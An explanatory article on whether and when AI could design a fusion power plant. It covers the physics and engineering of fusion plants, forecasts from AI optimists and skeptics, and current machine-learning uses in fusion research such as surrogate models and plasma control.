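# When could AI design a fusion power plant? How optimists and skeptics judge progress towards transformative science

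## What would it mean for AI to design a fusion power plant?

Fusion power is electricity generated from the energy that light atomic nuclei release when they merge. Researchers have worked towards it for decades, but nobody has yet built a fusion power plant. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) could design one, and how soon, has become a test case in a wider dispute about what AI will achieve in the coming decades. The same AI systems prove famous theorems and fail at ordinary office tasks. Optimists expect results on the scale of a working fusion plant to follow soon, while skeptics think the theorems are a special case and the failures are a better guide to what AI will achieve.

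Optimists and skeptics disagree partly about AI and partly about what "designing a fusion plant" means. The phrase can mean producing anything from a report of several hundred pages to a machine that sells electricity.

### How fusion works

Most projects plan to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei merge, they produce a helium nucleus and a neutron, which carries about four-fifths of the energy. The neutron has no electric charge, so magnetic fields cannot hold it. It flies into the surrounding wall, where its energy becomes heat that can drive a turbine. The helium nucleus stays behind and heats the remaining fuel.

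Nuclei repel one another, so they merge only when the fuel is extremely hot. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Carlos Paz-Soldan writes in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that fusion machines must reach hundreds of millions of degrees while superconducting magnets a few feet away stay extremely cold.

Magnetic fields can keep the plasma off the walls because its particles carry charge. A tokamak uses a doughnut-shaped field that is nearly symmetric around its central axis and relies on a current in the plasma. A stellarator uses a twisted, asymmetric field made mainly by external coils. It needs no large plasma current, but its shape is much harder to design and build. In laser fusion, lasers compress a small fuel target so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart. A power plant would have to repeat this all day.

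The usual measure of success is the energy gain, Q, which for a magnetic machine is the fusion power divided by the heating power that goes into the plasma. The helium produced by the reaction keeps about a fifth of the fusion energy, so when Q reaches 5, helium supplies half of the plasma's heating and the external heaters supply the other half. Above that point, physicists call the plasma a burning plasma. Magnetic experiments are well short of this, with helium so far supplying about 10% of the heating for a few seconds, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026).

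A fusion plant can have a Q above 1 and still use more electricity than it produces. If 50 megawatts of heating produce 100 megawatts of fusion power, Q is 2 and the plant has 150 megawatts of heat. A turbine working at 40% efficiency turns that into 60 megawatts of electricity. But if the heaters waste half the power they draw, they need 100 megawatts, which leaves the plant 40 megawatts short even before counting the power for pumps and refrigerators. With the same equipment and a Q of 10, the plant would produce 220 megawatts of electricity and have 120 left after powering the heaters. The Department of Energy also uses a second ratio, engineering gain, which is electricity produced divided by electricity consumed. It expects a pilot plant of 50 megawatts to need a Q above 10, and one of 300 megawatts to need perhaps 25 or more.

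Laser fusion has passed Q = 1 if the input counts only the laser light, not the electricity the laser consumed. The record shot at the National Ignition Facility in California released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of just over 4. The U.S. Department of Energy cites studies in which a power plant needs the laser's efficiency multiplied by the gain to be about 10. A laser that turned a tenth of its electricity into light would therefore need a gain of about 100, some 24 times the record.

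### What the designers have to settle

Engineers can design some parts of a fusion plant mostly by calculation, but for others they need to build and test hardware to find out what works. AI can speed up the calculation much more directly than the testing.

Calculation can settle more about the plasma than about other parts of the plant. Designers choose the plasma's shape, its current and the strength of the magnetic field, and then have to show that it will stay stable and keep its heat. The best-documented example is ARC, a tokamak plant that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) wants to build in Virginia. It will follow a smaller test machine, SPARC, now under construction in Massachusetts. The company's *New physics papers lay firm foundation for CFS’ ARC fusion power plant* describes modeling that included about 100 detailed supercomputer simulations. The design should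 produce roughly 1,100 megawatts of fusion power, which would leave 400 megawatts of electricity for the grid. *Steady state, core, operational optimization of an ARC-like tokamak* (2026) reports that predictions of the fusion power range from about 900 to 1,300 megawatts, with more detailed models generally giving lower figures.

That is a fairly narrow range for a machine that does not exist, but nobody has been able to compare these models with a burning plasma in a magnetic machine, because there has never been one. *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (2025) points out that the designs for both ARC and STEP, a planned British prototype, extrapolate from decades of experiments on plasmas that never ignited. Some instabilities also remain hard to predict. In a disruption, the plasma can lose its heat and a current of 12 million amperes within milliseconds,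 melting a thin layer of the wall and straining the vessel. CFS has decided to design for about one disruption a day because it thinks preventing all of them might be extremely hard, and it will test this strategy on SPARC.

Magnets are in a better position because engineers can compute the fields and forces and can test a magnet without a plasma. But the Department of Energy still wants evidence that the new high-temperature superconducting magnets can withstand a quench (a sudden loss of superconductivity) and exposure to fusion neutrons.

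Heat exhaust is less settled. A tokamak sends most of its waste heat and its spent helium to a region called the divertor. In a compact plant, the heat flowing along the magnetic field towards the divertor would exceed 10 gigawatts per square meter if nothing spread it out, compared with megawatts per square meter from a propane torch. CFS plans to add a little neon or argon, which makes the plasma there radiate its energy in all directions and cool into a layer of neutral gas before it reaches the wall. Even with this cooling, the surface would have to withstand 10 to 20 megawatts per square meter continuously. Simulations can compare such schemes, but the U.S. Department of Energy lists no divertor solution as validated for a pilot plant.

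Calculation can tell designers less about how the wall materials will behave. Fusion neutrons knock atoms out of position and turn some elements into others, which makes the metal swell and grow brittle. According to the department, it is still unclear whether existing classes of material can survive the damage expected in a plant. Researchers model the damage, starting with single atoms, and irradiate samples in fission reactors as a substitute for fusion conditions. The United States does not yet have a facility that can expose materials to neutrons like those of a fusion plant.

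Tritium is scarce, so a fusion plant has to make its own in a blanket, a lithium-containing layer around the plasma. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which can create one new tritium nucleus if it strikes lithium. Some neutrons are inevitably lost, so many designs add beryllium or lead, which release extra neutrons when struck. Software that tracks neutrons can estimate whether the plant breeds more tritium than it burns. It is much harder to calculate how much of that tritium will seep into hot metal, or how quickly operators can extract the rest. No one has yet built and validated a fusion blanket.

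Neutrons also make the inside of the machine radioactive, so robots have to replace worn parts. A plant that spends half the year under repair will not pay for itself. Designers can plan for this (ARC's vacuum vessel is replaceable), but the department considers remote maintenance unproven at the pace a plant would need.

Cost depends on all of the above. In Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Four CFS physicists answer your burning questions about our ARC power plant*, Alex Creely, who leads the engineering of ARC's conceptual design, says recent physics research favors a fatter doughnut with a narrower hole. But once the team accounted for the cost of magnets, shielding and component lifetimes, the cheapest overall design was a thinner doughnut with a wider hole. The National Academies' *Bringing Fusion to the U.S. Grid* (2021) concluded that a fusion system's economics and safety depend mainly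 on its materials and on the systems that extract power and breed fuel. Those parts have the least test data, so any cost estimate made today, by a person or an AI model, relies on incomplete data.

The parts also constrain one another. Changing the coolant affects the blanket, tritium recovery, pipe corrosion and turbine efficiency. The department notes that there is no validated computer model of a whole plant. An AI system told to find the best design would have to combine separate models of varying quality, and it might well choose a design that looks best only because of errors in the weakest of them.

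### From concept to engineering design

Engineers usually divide design into preconceptual, conceptual, preliminary and final stages, each more detailed than the one before. In *Thoughts on milestone based program*, a set of Department of Energy slides, Mandrekas asks that a preconceptual design include the plant's scientific and technical goals, the main innovations it still needs, and a basis for a range of costs and dates. The National Academies place conceptual and preliminary design before construction.

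Experiments come early in this sequence. The Department of Energy's Milestone Program pays fusion companies only when they reach agreed targets. The DOE Office of Science's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) strongly encouraged the more advanced applicants to demonstrate a plasma gain above 1, or equivalent conditions in a substitute fuel, before their preliminary design review. It also expected projections of net electricity to keep improving during final design and construction.

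In June 2026 the US Department of Energy approved a preconceptual design from Xcimer Energy, a laser-fusion company in Denver. The submission ran to 724 pages, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE approval of Xcimer fusion power plant preconceptual design* (2026), and covered performance targets, economics, engineering requirements for each system, safety and environmental analyses, and the technology the company still has to develop. The plant, called Athena, would fire as often as once a second inside a curtain of flowing molten salt, which absorbs the neutrons, breeds tritium and carries away the heat. Because the flow constantly replaces the salt, the design avoids part of the problem of damaged walls. Athena would use two laser beamlines, compared with 192 at the National Ignition Facility, according to Nuclear News' *DOE approves Xcimer’s laser fusion power plant design* (2026).

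Xcimer's next steps are full-scale tests of subsystems, engineering validation and preparation for an integrated demonstration. The department has therefore approved a plan, by a fairly demanding standard. A month earlier, it approved a similar report from Zap Energy after a panel of experts from national laboratories and research institutions had reviewed it in detail, according to the company's *U.S. Department of Energy Approves Fusion Pilot Plant Preconceptual Design Milestone* (2026). Zap's plant would squeeze the plasma by running an electric current through it. The company's report also covers remote handling, accident analysis and decommissioning.

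The five ARC papers, which are peer-reviewed and have 58 authors and 226 pages in total, deal almost entirely with the plasma. One is an overview, and the others cover heat exhaust, disruptions, performance and stability. They specify many details of the design, including a plasma center line 4.6 meters from the machine's axis, a field of 11.4 tesla there, and 15-minute pulses with one-minute pauses. *Impact of energetic alpha particles on core turbulence* (2026) calls ARC one of the first plant concepts designed from the outset with first-principles calculations of how heat and particles escape. The papers leave out most of the engineering, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems says it is only now giving more attention.

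So Athena's report covers a whole plant in outline, while the ARC papers treat one part of a plant in depth. Neither is an engineering design, which would include the drawings, tolerances, material specifications and welding procedures that a contractor needs. ARC's design is also still changing. The first concept study, *ARC* (2014), described a smaller machine in which failures of materials and exhaust components "should and will occur", since operators could readily repair them. The ARC papers describe version 3A, and the company is already working on its successors. Peer review is a check on the papers' reasoning, but the reviewers also had no burning plasma to test it against.

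### Four milestones

It helps to separate four things that people might mean by success:

1. A fusion plant design on paper. Athena is an early version of this. A complete one would go all the way to engineering drawings.
2. A design validated by experiment. Tests have shown that the plasma, the divertor, the blanket and the materials behave as the designers assumed.
3. A plant that works. The National Academies give a usable standard for a first pilot plant: at least about 50 megawatts of electricity at peak, more electricity produced than consumed over three hours or longer, and tritium that the plant itself makes, extracts and reuses.
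4. Commercial power. Plants run reliably enough, and cheaply enough, that customers buy the electricity and companies build more of them.

The second and third milestones can overlap. CFS intends to test ARC's exhaust system on SPARC before it finalizes the last components to go into the plant, so validation would continue during construction. Some combinations of heat, neutrons and magnetic forces may first occur in the plant itself. However good the design, the minimum time for the later milestones depends more on experiments and construction than on intelligence.

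### Tool, collaborator or sole designer

AI's role can vary as much as the milestone. In the most modest role, AI is a tool. Fusion researchers already use surrogate models, which are fast machine-learned approximations of slow physics simulations. The U.S. Department of Energy reports that one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for turbulence at the plasma's edge, cuts a calculation from several hours to a fraction of a millisecond. An engineer can then compare thousands of variants instead of a few. The engineer still decides what to compare, and the quality of the simulations and measurements used to train the surrogate limits its accuracy.

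Much of the current dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model can work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as code, search or simulators. As a collaborator, an agent might propose a new coil shape, write the code to simulate it, read the results and try again, while physicists set the requirements and judge the designs. As the sole designer, it would start from a request such as "400 megawatts to the grid at a competitive price", make every trade-off, notice its own mistakes and return the complete design. It would presumably also have to specify which experiments it needed, even if people ran them.

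How far a model can go along this scale depends partly on the available checkers, meaning anything that tests an answer independently of the model that gave it. Software can confirm every step of a mathematical proof. Good simulators can test the shape of a plasma, within the limits already described. But only a physical test can adequately check a wall that has to last for years under neutron bombardment. These differences give more reason to doubt that success with theorems will carry over to a whole plant than to doubt that it will carry over to plasma physics.

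The other common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Designing a plant can take years. Xcimer's approval for the first stage of design alone came three years after the department selected the company for the program. A 50% success rate is also too low for a plant, where one unnoticed error in the tritium balance could leave it without fuel. Models could still do much of the design work through short tasks with reliable checks, provided that a person or an AI system combines the results correctly.

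A forecast about AI and fusion can be scored only if it specifies a milestone and the AI's role in reaching it. One person may expect an agent to write a report like Athena's on its own within a few years, while another may doubt that AI will bring cheap fusion power before 2050. Both could be right, even though they seem to disagree, because their forecasts are about different milestones.

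## What do optimists and skeptics predict, and for when?

Public forecasts about AI rarely specify any of the four milestones. Most are about AI's general abilities or its effect on medicine, where company leaders have made their boldest promises. None of the forecasts below gives a date for an AI-designed fusion plant, so readers have to infer a date from what the forecasters expect in other fields.

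### The company leaders

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, raised the question of why the company does not simply discover "a cure for every disease, nuclear fusion, cheap rockets" and license the technology. He answered that such work would eventually be the company's most important and most profitable. This is a prediction of sorts, but it has no date or milestone. Physicists discovered fusion long ago, so OpenAI would presumably license a plant design, backed by enough evidence that somebody would pay for it.

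Altman has been more definite about AI in general. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if there were no models by 2030 that could do things humans cannot (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). He also thought it would become "very plausible" within another couple of years that AI would make scientific discoveries people could not make on their own. Such a discovery might help fusion a great deal or not at all.

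Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of this type in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, starting once "powerful AI" existed, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026. That forecast was for biology and medicine, but *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes AI chief executives as predicting a century's worth of progress within a few years, without limiting it to any field.

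Amodei repeated the medical forecast in November 2026, in a video for investors who might buy Anthropic's shares. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. That would be before the end of 2036, which is also when the earlier essay's ten years would end if powerful AI arrived in 2026. Anthropic's seven founders were more careful in their letter to investors, writing that AI would speed up medicine profoundly, "potentially curing" major diseases.

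Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the CBS program *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of disease might be within reach in the next decade or so. That June, he told *Wired* that human-level AI could also solve the problem of finding new energy sources, but he did not forecast a particular kind of power plant.

### After the mathematics results

Several people, including Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, brought their predicted dates forward sharply in the autumn of 2026. In 2025 Patel gave a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI across the board) by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. Early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026)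 now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Mathematics was a large part of the reason. According to Patel, models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 a model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models are best at, because researchers can measure whether a new training method works without a deep theory of why. If AI takes over that research, each generation of models will help produce the next one faster, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Patel thinks this could bring as much progress in one year as there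 was between GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and GPT-6.

Others expect it to happen sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027, according to *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Christiano wants companies to pause work on more capable models until safety research catches up. Such a pause would delay superintelligence but wouldn't prove his forecast wrong, because the forecast assumes no slowdown.

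These forecasts are about what software will be able to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, warns that people use "timelines" to mean different things, including the time until a system with some ability exists and the time until it affects the physical world. For fusion, the gap between these two could be long, because an AI system that matched every plasma physicist in 2028 would still have to wait for test results that nobody has yet.

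### The skeptics

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are skeptical mainly about speed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they expected AI to transform the economy over decades. Their use of "normal" covers technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet. A few months later, they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

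The mathematics results have not changed this view much. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless/until there’s a discontinuity" and said he was not worried about recursive self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleague Rishi Bommasani announced STABL, a research organization that will study the prospects of recursive self-improvement, among other topics. They call advanced AI transformative but still expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organizations than on what models can do.

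Narayanan gave the fullest version of the argument in September 2026, after Anthropic had published a chart of how much of its own research AI was doing. He objected that handing tasks to AI is a long way from automating a whole process, and that automating a whole process need not speed up progress. He cites programming as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, and they ship software moderately faster, but they still need engineers and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects that in other fields, too, AI will take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, while people do the essential work in between, which is hard to formalize. He therefore predicts no sudden break even if AI automates every task in most cognitive jobs.

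Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, is harsher in tone and less specific about dates. In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, Marcus (2026) answered Amodei's video by arguing that cancer is many diseases and will take more than a decade to eradicate, and called the promise about mental illness "absolute fantasy". Two months earlier, in *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus (2026) rejected both reassurances from company leaders and warnings that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Marcus does not forecast in either piece when AI will do great science, and "more than a decade" would be true of a cancer cure in 2040 or in 2140.

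Doctors and scientists have objected mainly to the deadlines. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, considers it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. Not all the doubters are hostile to AI. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* opens with Eric Topol, a cardiologist who researches medical uses of AI and considers himself a "superfan" of Hassabis.

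Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, is one of the field's most prominent skeptics, and has a different objection. He thinks that language models don't understand the physical world and that human-level AI will need another approach. But in October 2024 he wrote that it would take "several years if not a decade", and pointed out that this hardly differed from the estimate at the time of Altman, one of the most prominent optimists, of several thousand days. LeCun added that it could take much longer.

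### Forecasts in between

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects large changes to come more slowly. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040, meaning Erdil thinks it is about equally likely to come before or after then. Erdil sees a 10–20% chance that the next three years will bring an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself past every human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

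Erdil's dates may have moved too. He took part in a 2025 podcast episode titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which would mean about 2055. His earlier forecast used a different term, and people define AGI in many ways, but his estimate appears to have shifted by about 15 years in little more than a year.

### A fusion plant as a thought experiment

Amit Sahai (2026), a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes an AI-designed fusion plant in more detail in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, though as a thought experiment and without a date. Sahai imagines an AI system proposing a one-terawatt plant, equivalent to 2,500 plants the size of ARC. The plant would control fusion in a way no human had thought of, and robots would be ready to build it.

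Sahai assumes that AI can produce such a design and argues that people should not build it until communities of experts understand why it works and why it should be safe. AI could do the proofs, but they would hold only within a model of the plant, so people would need to understand the model, the experimental evidence for it and how wrong it might be. He expects this to take many groups of mathematicians and scientists, each studying an AI system's ideas for months or a year.

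That makes Sahai hard to classify. He has seen AI systems produce "beautiful new ideas" and expects better ones, so he is optimistic about their ability. But he would also deliberately put a slow human step between a design on paper and a working plant. The more original the design, the longer that step would take, because nobody could draw on experience with similar plants.

### Most of the dates fall within a lifetime

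The dates that optimists and skeptics predict for transformative AI are much closer together than arguments over "hype" can suggest. Those arguments can give the impression that optimists expect it soon and skeptics expect it never, or centuries from now. The last column of the table shows how old somebody who is 20 in 2026 would be at each predicted date.

| Forecaster | What is supposed to happen | By when | Age |
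|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (35–65% chance) | End of 2027 | 21 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | 2030 | 24 |
| Amodei | Cancer and three other kinds of illness are "relics of the past" | 2036 | 30 |
| Erdil | Full automation (median) | 2040 | 34 |

On a slower schedule than any in the table, AI might produce a good plant design only in 2055, and testing and construction might take another 20 years. The plant would then open in 2075, when the 20-year-old would be 69. Both figures are only illustrations, and the real dates could be later. But a 20-year-old who accepted that schedule and rejected every promise made by a company leader could still reasonably expect to see the plant.

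So an AI company can exaggerate what will happen in five years, and the same thing could still happen in thirty. Calling the five-year prediction "hype" has no bearing on the thirty-year one. Narayanan and Kapoor's "decades" also fits within a lifetime, and they probably wouldn't regard this as a concession.

### What they actually disagree about

Four things have to happen before an AI-designed fusion plant can produce power. AI has to keep getting more capable, it has to become reliable, its skill at work a computer can check has to carry over to work in the physical world, and people have to adopt what it produces. Optimists and skeptics differ on which of these they doubt.

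Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how fast AI capability will grow. Kokotajlo thinks that if the supply of computer chips and real-world data stayed roughly fixed while AI worked on making better use of them, each improvement would probably speed up the next for long enough to produce about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to support that prediction. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also argues that no such explosion is imminent. Narayanan's argument does not depend on capability stalling. He thinks current agents have weaknesses in open-ended research, such as in creativity and judgment, but sets these aside because developers might soon overcome them.

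Few people claim that AI is already reliable. When a reader objected that the progress Patel described did not match their experience of using AI at work, Patel largely agreed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He thinks current AI is worse than humans at almost everything, and notes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot work as his video editor. This is an example of the reliability gap, the difference between what a model can sometimes do and what it does dependably enough to be relied on. Patel expects AI research to close the gap, while Narayanan has argued that closing it takes experience. As the forecaster Ajeya Cotra summarizes that argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), developers can learn from a self-driving car's failures only after they happen on real roads, and people may not want to be the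 test subjects. A fusion plant offers far fewer chances to learn this way than a car does.

For fusion, the most important question is probably whether AI's success at checkable work will carry over to physical work. Patel argues that developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and that methods that improve such scores have tended to help elsewhere. The transformer, for example, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation. A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that Patel had skipped over most of the work, which is turning a vague goal into a score that AI cannot game. Tadepalli considers faster AI research evidence that AI will become superhuman at AI research, but says the step from there to expertise in everything may depend on data from other fields. In fusion, those data would include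 measurements of a burning plasma and of walls damaged by fusion neutrons, which AI research cannot supply.

Even mathematical results can take a long time to become useful in engineering. The Millennium Prize problem that Patel mentions concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers routinely use to describe how fluids flow. Kovac writes in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that practical uses of the solution may be years away, if they come at all. Engineers were already getting useful approximate answers from the equations without it.

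Optimists and skeptics disagree less about adoption than they seem to. Kapoor and his colleagues expect organizations to change slowly. Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that drug company executives think AI cannot bypass clinical trials and regulatory approval. The 2025 podcast with Erdil included the argument that the Industrial Revolution took more than extra horsepower, since farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed at about the same time. Altman, an optimist, also told Conversations with Tyler that society might take much longer to become comfortable with AI in charge than AI would take to become good at making decisions.

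Small disagreements over these conditions can produce a large disagreement over the outcome. Suppose one person gives each condition an 80% chance of holding by a given date, provided the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. For a second person who gives each condition 60%, it is about 13%. The first person's estimate is about three times the second's, although they differ by only 20 percentage points on each condition.

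The conditions also matter more for some milestones than for others. A design on paper needs capability and a fair amount of reliability, but it could exist before anyone knew whether its assumptions about materials were right. Validating the design tests whether the AI's ability carries over to physical work. Commercial power needs all four conditions, including willing customers, regulators and investors. Kokotajlo could therefore be right about 2027 even if commercial fusion is still decades away.

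### What the forecasters have to gain

Amodei made his medical forecast in a video made to sell shares. Altman's company needs investors and customers who believe in large future benefits. He has also invested in Helion, a fusion company, so he stands to gain through both companies if people expect AI to bring fusion power soon. Hassabis helps lead the AI work of a company that sells AI. None of this shows their forecasts are wrong. They have also seen unreleased models, and people who expect a technology to succeed tend to start companies that build it.

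Critics have interests of their own. Marcus has built a large readership on doubting AI companies and would have something to lose by changing his mind in public. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing a book on AI as normal technology for publication in 2027. LeCun runs a company that is developing an alternative to language models. Drug companies know a lot about clinical trials, but they would lose standing if outsiders made their methods look slow. The AI Futures Project is best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, which gives it some reason to prefer that year.

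Predictions are more informative when they do not suit the speaker's position. Erdil works for one of the leading AI companies but still puts full automation in 2040. Patel argued for a year and a half that models lacked basic learning abilities, then moved his own date forward. Altman promoted GPT-6 as a possible breakthrough for science, but told his interviewer that he did not expect it to replace the experts OpenAI consults about other countries.

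## What does AI already do in fusion research?

Fusion researchers have used machine learning for years, so there are results to compare with the forecasts. Most come from small neural networks that each do one job. The frontier models in the forecasts have only recently begun to help with design.

Designing any part of a fusion machine means repeatedly proposing a design, testing it in a simulation or an experiment, and deciding what to change. In its older uses, AI predicts how something people designed will behave, or keeps a plasma within limits people have set. In the newest uses, a language model chooses what to try next.

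### Predicting and controlling the plasma

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility became the first laboratory to get more energy from a fusion target than the laser delivered to the target, a result known as ignition. Before the shot, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs the facility, had used a machine-learning model to estimate a 74% chance of ignition. Brian Spears and colleagues described the model in *Science* in 2025. They trained a neural network on simulated shots and corrected it with measurements from real ones.

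The forecast came true, but one success is weak evidence that the model is good. A model that gave a 50% chance would have looked almost as accurate. Physicists had designed the target and the laser pulse, and the model only assessed their work. Such forecasts are probably most useful for choosing which designs to test with the facility's scarce shots.

AI has a more active role in controlling plasmas. A plasma can become unstable within milliseconds, so computers have to adjust a tokamak's magnets and heating continuously. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used reinforcement learning to control the magnets of a tokamak called TCV. Their program practiced in a simulator, learning by trial and error to earn a high score, and then held real plasmas in complex shapes. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) presents this work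 as the basis for the company's current fusion projects.

The TCV controller did one job on one machine. Most learned controllers since then have also been stand-alone demonstrations, according to Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025) in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*. They present PACMAN, a software framework from Princeton that instead lets many models share the measurements and controls of DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. PACMAN first collects the measurements and checks them for errors. Learned models then estimate what the plasma is doing or is about to do, and controllers turn these estimates into commands. A final stage keeps the commands within fixed limits before sending them to the machine. The cycle takes about 20 milliseconds and repeats continuously, according to one of the developers in the American Nuclear Society's *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak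 ML control models* (2026).

The Princeton team describes five experiments with PACMAN, in which the learned models had very different amounts of control.

| Purpose of the experiment | What the learned model produced | What turned it into a command |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a target pressure and keep heat in the core | Power settings for the particle beams and microwaves | Simple conversion, within fixed limits |
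| Avoid tearing modes | Probability that one will form | A fixed rule that re-aims one microwave source at 10%, a second at 20%, and so on |
| Predict bursts from the plasma's edge | Probability of a burst | A separate algorithm outside PACMAN |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Estimated strength of the waves | A formula that adjusts beam power |
| Steer density and rotation towards a target | A simplified description of the plasma | A conventional optimizer |

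A learned model chose the settings itself only in the first experiment. In the others, it gave conventional software information that no sensor could supply in time. Such information can help prevent a tearing mode, an instability that breaks up the magnetic field's orderly structure and lets heat escape. Conventional controllers can respond only after a tearing mode has begun. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (Hale, 2026) reports that the learned model gave about 200 milliseconds' warning, enough time to change the plasma and avoid the instability.

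For safety, a PACMAN controller does nothing if a measurement it needs is missing, and if two controllers send conflicting commands, PACMAN sends neither. Rothstein and colleagues concede that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest that later versions could shut the plasma down in an orderly way instead. PACMAN is also too slow for some emergencies, such as when the plasma moves up or down towards the wall in less than a millisecond.

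Progress in frontier models does little directly for this type of control. PACMAN's most flexible method of installing a neural network limits each file to about three megabytes. Agnello, Brooks and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges and opportunities for AI to help deliver fusion energy* that language models take seconds to answer, while control needs an answer within milliseconds. Recent gains have come more from better engineering. Hale reports that building PACMAN and installing its first model took months, but installing the second took a couple of days.

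With better control, engineers might also design a plant around a plasma that performs well but needs constant correction. However, a new plant would lack the records that make these models accurate. The model that predicts edge bursts on DIII-D, for example, was trained on more than a decade of that machine's experiments in one operating mode.

### Fast substitutes for slow simulations

AI takes part in the design loop through surrogate models, which learn to predict the results of slower physics codes. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical example from laser fusion, in which the designer wants to vary the thickness of five layers in a fuel capsule. A detailed physics code first simulates about 3,000 combinations of thicknesses. A neural network then learns to predict the code's results,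 including the density and temperature of the fuel over time, from the five thicknesses alone. The training takes about an hour on four processors. In earlier work with the same tool, the physics code took around five minutes per run and the network about two microseconds.

The network has learned a pattern from 3,000 examples without the equations that produced them, and it can be accurate within the range of those examples. Agnello and colleagues write that outside that range, conventional surrogates are of limited or no use, and many AI models give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence. They add that by the time researchers have run enough simulations to train a surrogate, they have often found the answer they wanted by conventional means.

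*Diffusion for Fusion* (Padidar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative model that proposes a stellarator shape from properties the user specifies, whereas a surrogate predicts the properties from the shape. The shapes were meant to have quasisymmetry, a regularity in the strength of the magnetic field that stops particles from drifting outwards. In the examples shown, the deviation from quasisymmetry was below 2.5% when the requested properties came from the training data, and below 6% when they did not. The researchers were aiming for less than 1%, which they consider necessary for good confinement, so the model's proposals would be starting points for further optimization.

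More data should help, but producing it takes a lot of computing. Several members of the same team later simulated how the fast helium nuclei from fusion reactions would move in about 180,000 stellarator designs, which took 25,000 hours on graphics processors and more than 500,000 hours on ordinary ones. *Generative modeling for fusion* (Padidar, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still lists designs unlike those in the training data as a problem for future work. This matters because a power plant's plasma would be outside the range of every magnetic fusion experiment so far.

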